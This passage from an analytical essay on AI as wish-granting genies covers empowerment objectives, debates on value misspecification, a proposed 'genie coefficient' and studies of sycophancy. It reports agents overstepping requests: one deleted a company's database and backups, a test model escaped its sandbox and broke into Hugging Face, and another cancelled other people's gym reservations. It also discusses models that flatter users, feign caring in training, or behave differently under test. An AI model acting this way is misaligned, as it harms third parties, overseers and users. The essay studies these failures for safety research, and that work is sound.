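| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there. An assistant that served the user's inferred goal froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that empowered the user had less reason to do this, because it already assumed in its calculations that the bystander would wander.

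These are toy worlds, and the rates include even small losses of empowerment. They don't show that empowerment is worse for bystanders than guessing the user's goals, and in the last two rows it is much better. But a genie can still harm other people when its goal leaves out what the user wants. The man with the Outcome Pump might have more free time if his elderly mother died, and a genie that maximised only *his* options could count that in favour of the explosion.

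The obvious remedy is to count everyone. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, with no significant change in the rest. The user reached fewer goals under this training. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and say there is no correct weighting to look up. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure for whole populations that combines power fairly across people and over time. The measure also allows for people's limited reasoning, which the paper says earlier measures ignored. The machine needs no belief about what anyone's goals are, but it does need a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and its builders still have to decide what counts as fair.

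People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, but they wouldn't want a helpful machine to keep them childless to preserve those options. The mathematics treats a lost holiday and a lost freedom alike. Suppose a genie lets the teacher with cancer choose among 1,024 shades of paint for her hospital room. If each shade counts as a different state of the world, that choice can be worth up to 10 bits, while the choice between her two treatments is worth at most 1 bit. To put the treatment choice first, the genie has to know that it matters more to her.

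## Language models as wish-granters

A present-day chatbot would know that the treatment matters more to the teacher than the paint does. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies then train them to follow instructions. They imitate particular individuals poorly, as the studies of digital twins found. But they know what people in general care about and take requests in ordinary words, which makes them the closest thing to a talking genie that anyone has built.

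Understanding what a wisher means, being moved to do it, and serving her good are three abilities that are easy to confuse. A con artist understands what his victim wants but does something else, while a tobacconist understands his customer and sells her the cigarettes she asks for, even though they may eventually kill her. The debate about language models has mostly been about understanding and obedience, and much less about whether their answers are good for the people who get them.

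### Has the 2007 post aged badly?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called cubefox wrote that it had "not aged well", citing LaMDA and InstructGPT, early language models that Google and OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Such a model is an oracle, which cubefox counted as a genie that can only produce text. It may invent facts or do a job badly, but it tries to give people what they want and doesn't look for perverse readings of the request. The Outcome Pump had only scanners and a photograph, but cubefox thought these models had picked up common sense by learning to imitate human writing.

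Another reader, Gwern, replied with an example about poetry. Every week for about a year, he had asked ChatGPT to write a poem that didn't rhyme, and it kept writing rhyming quatrains. When he complained, it defended the poem, even if it could correctly list the words that rhymed. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this. An older and much less capable model, which hadn't been through the same later training, wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza on its first attempt. Gwern therefore blamed the stage of training in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly.

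The model knew what a rhyme was and rhymed anyway, so ignorance can't explain this failure. But the rhymes were harmless, and the models Gwern tested are now old. Cubefox is right on the broad question. If someone asks a current chatbot how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main.

Yudkowsky replied that cubefox had misunderstood the post. In the note he added to the post in May 2024, he complained that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He pointed out that the story contains no AI and that its lesson is about how complex human values are. The complexity matters because anyone who builds a superintelligence has to get those values into its goals, which is a different task from getting them into its knowledge.

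Some readers thought it odd to stress that the story contains no AI, since Yudkowsky had written elsewhere of people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". They are surely right that the Pump stands for one, but his main point still holds. The Pump never interprets the wisher's words, so the story can't have been about machines that misunderstand what people say.

Cubefox also answered that these models not only understand what people want but, to a large extent, do it. That is evidence about the models' motivation as well as their understanding. It doesn't show why they do as people ask, or whether they still would if they could do far more than write.

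### The genie that knows and doesn't care

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger had distinguished between knowing what we mean and caring about it in an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering Richard Loosemore, who argued that a machine that couldn't tell "maximise human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would be too confused about the world to be dangerous. This seems to imply that any machine clever enough to be dangerous is also clever enough to know what we mean, so we need only tell it to do what we mean.

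Bensinger agrees that a superintelligence would know what its programmers meant. But it acts on goals they gave it at the start, when it was a much simpler program and they didn't fully understand human values themselves. By the time it can see what they meant, it has no reason to prefer their meaning to what they wrote. The programmers could add an instruction to work out their real meaning later and adopt it, but they would have to put that instruction into the simple program correctly, before the superintelligence existed to help them. Another colleague, Nate Soares, likewise argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that the machine will act as programmed, and that its program may be a poor fit for what its makers intended.

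Bensinger had in mind an AI whose goals somebody writes down. Language models instead learned what people mean while they were still too weak to do much damage, and developers could then use that understanding when training the models' behaviour. One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought this removed the old paradox that a machine must understand people before it can care about them, but is already deadly by the time it understands them. The same reader added that training might still produce a machine that only pretended to care.

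In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should become more optimistic. His argument was about value identification, the task of giving designers an explicit function that measures how good any outcome is. This requires more than understanding human values but less than caring about them. A machine that understands human values might still not provide the function, because it might lie or keep quiet. Barnett did not claim that the three had expected AI to fail to understand human values.

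Barnett's evidence that they had expected this to be hard includes a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares described the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron until the room floods, and called the story "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett also quoted Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. Yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it would give its judgement when asked. Designers could use its answers as their function. Yudkowsky had asked in his post only for the judgements "you would make", and Barnett thought a judge as good as an average human met that standard.

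Soares replied that ordinary moral questions are the easy part. GPT-4 can tell you to call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The hard part is finding something that stays good when a very powerful machine pursues it as far as it can. Such a machine could construct outcomes that a language model judges to be wonderful but that aren't, so the model's verdict has the same problem as other proxies.

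Barnett asked whether ordinary humans could pass this test. Soares thought sufficiently careful people could, but only indirectly, by designing a process to work out what was worth wanting. He wouldn't trust a language model imitating a person to take their place, because small flaws in how it thought things through could lead to large differences in what it finally chose.

Other people in the exchange argued over whether an AI that consults GPT-4 is progress. One pointed out that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Someone replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI and have access to everything the AI is considering.

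Another dispute was whether caring is harder to produce than understanding. A defender of the pessimists said that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, since its predictions fail, but a machine with the wrong goals can still predict well. A critic replied that developers can make training penalise bad behaviour too. Developers do this, but a machine that had other goals and behaved well to advance them would score the same in training as one that cared.

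I don't think Barnett's historical point should be dismissed, because a usable human-level judge turned out to be much easier to get than his opponents' writings suggest. But such a judge may not be good enough for every genie. A genie that could rearrange a city might immediately find options that the judge badly misjudges, while a chatbot that drafts letters never searches far enough to find them.

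### Doing what you mean without sharing your values

Yudkowsky said that a safe genie must share the wisher's judgement criteria. One of his readers disagreed, writing that the genie need only want to give you what you are really wishing for, which is whatever you would give yourself if you had its powers. For example, a butler can serve a family well while finding their tastes appalling.

In a discussion of Bensinger's essay, another commenter imagined such a genie as a superintelligence that works out the intention behind any command and carries it out, provided the command comes with the right authorisation code. It has nobody's values. It might do a great deal of good if its owner were truly altruistic, but it might do horrible things to humanity if selfish people got hold of the code. The commenter still called it a safe wish-fulfiller for whoever makes the wish.

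That argument holds for misreadings, and it refutes the claim that sharing values is the only route to safety. But it shows at most that the genie is safe for the wisher. If he intends his neighbours to disappear, a genie that understands him perfectly is more dangerous to them than one that gets the wish wrong. Even the wisher is safe only if he intends the right thing, which the sick man who believed in treatment A did not.

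An obedient genie also needs a motive for obeying, and that motive might be very unlike a butler's. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that an AI with alien motives could still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations its training didn't cover. The essay's author, who was about to start work at Anthropic, is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down chances to gain power over humans.

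### What agents did in 2026

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers now wrap it in a *harness*, ordinary software that lets it use things like a browser, a command line or a payment system, and people call the combination an agent. It can work through many steps without checking back. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compared agents with the genies of folklore. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe three cases:

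- In April an agent hit a snag during a routine task at a company, tried to solve it, and ended up deleting the company's database and all the backups.
- In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test, and it broke into another company.
- An agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, according to a report in August.

The July case is the best documented. OpenAI asked an AI for the highest possible score on a test of hacking ability. It had turned off the safety filters that normally prevent hacking and confined the test to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The AI got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, though nobody had asked it to. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, quote OpenAI's description of the AI as "hyperfocused on finding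 a solution". They say that it took its goal of a high score literally and inferred that it could get the test answers from Hugging Face's servers.

The three cases illustrate different faults. The gym agent understood its user and got the place, but it harmed the people who lost theirs, so it was safe at most for the wisher. The database case may have been a blunder of the kind a tired engineer could make. In the hacking test, a model that skilled could presumably have said, if asked, that OpenAI didn't want a real company attacked, so it probably didn't misunderstand. However, OpenAI had asked for hacking and removed the usual restraints, so the case is a poor guide to how a model treats a request for a restaurant booking.

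Cases like these come to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often it does. After the July attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems, according to a news report that a reader quoted beneath Schneier and Raghavan's essay. That gives a rough rate of about one incident per 47,000 runs, but it covers only break-ins, and a model can overstep a request in many smaller ways.

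### Measuring whether an agent keeps to the request

Simon Willison, an AI researcher, asked Anthropic's Fable model to find the cause of a stray scroll bar. It found the bug after opening browsers, writing its own screenshot tool, building a page to reproduce the fault and setting up a local web server to take measurements. Willison called it "relentlessly proactive". The Chinese company Moonshot has warned that its latest model may show "excessive proactiveness" and make decisions its user didn't expect.

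*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) proposes measuring this tendency with a score for the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, a measure of economic inequality. Judges would assess whether the AI did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. An AI can fail by misreading the request, such as by buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. It can also get the right result in a way that harms other people, as the gym agent did. Schneier and Raghavan would score these failures both separately and together, give more weight to those that do more harm, and test the same model in several harnesses to find out which limits work. They would also measure whether the model does the job at all, since one that refused everything or never stopped asking questions would otherwise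 get a perfect score.

They say that no major benchmark measures this, although they mention narrower work, including tests of cheating by coding agents and a finding that AIs under pressure use tools they have been told not to use. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes this, saying that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. Both claims can be true, because a test of whether a coding agent fakes its results measures one way of betraying a request, but not how often agents betray requests across all the things people ask them to do.

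Schneier and Raghavan want the tests to be tempting, with real tools that the agent can misuse and some tasks that it can't complete honestly. One reader compared this to putting a loaded gun in a safe, leaving a toddler in the room and waiting for the gun to go off. The worry is fair, since the July attack began as a test. Another reader pointed out that an AI may be able to tell when someone is testing it, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

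### Whether it does the user any good

An agent could have a perfect genie coefficient and still be bad for its user, as the tobacconist is for his customer. With chatbots, the usual worry is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

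The researchers assigned the answers at random, so they can attribute these differences to the flattery. The study is good evidence that people can approve of advice that isn't good. It is weaker evidence about anyone's best interests, because it measured what people said shortly afterwards that they were willing to do, not whether they made up with their friends. Some of them may also have been right to hold out for an apology.

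In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort the user's picture of reality, lead her to value judgements that aren't really hers, or get her to act against her own values. In one example from the study, reported by the news site The Decoder, someone having trouble in a relationship asks whether their partner is being manipulative, and Claude says yes without asking anything further.

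Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's account of the study, about one conversation in 1,300 carried a serious risk of distorted beliefs, and about one in 6,000 carried a serious risk of distorted action. In a week's sample of 1.5 million conversations, that is still roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations. The rates were substantially higher when people talked about relationships and how to live, the subjects where a bad genie could do a person the most harm.

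Figures this small depend heavily on the classifiers' accuracy. The classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time, but they could still have wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, which would make about 750 of those 1,150 cases false alarms. They may also have missed real cases.

Users' ratings of these conversations matter more for the genie. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's judgement instead of their own, and some users said they regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. So even a wisher's later approval is not evidence against an error in what the wisher believes.

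Nobody can tell from a transcript whether the advice was bad. The partner may really have been manipulative, and a blunt yes might then have been very useful to the user. The classifiers also rely on a normative assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, about which value judgements are a user's own. A hedonist might not care whose judgement it was, as long as the user ended up happier.

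A better test would borrow from Levitt's coin-toss experiment. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a more or less flattering assistant, ask them at the start what they hoped for from the year, and follow up with them, and perhaps their friends, six months or a year later. That would measure how people's lives went instead of how much they liked the conversation. The researchers would still have to choose what counts as a good outcome, since a volunteer who had lost a friend and was happy about it would be a success under one theory of well-being and a failure under another.
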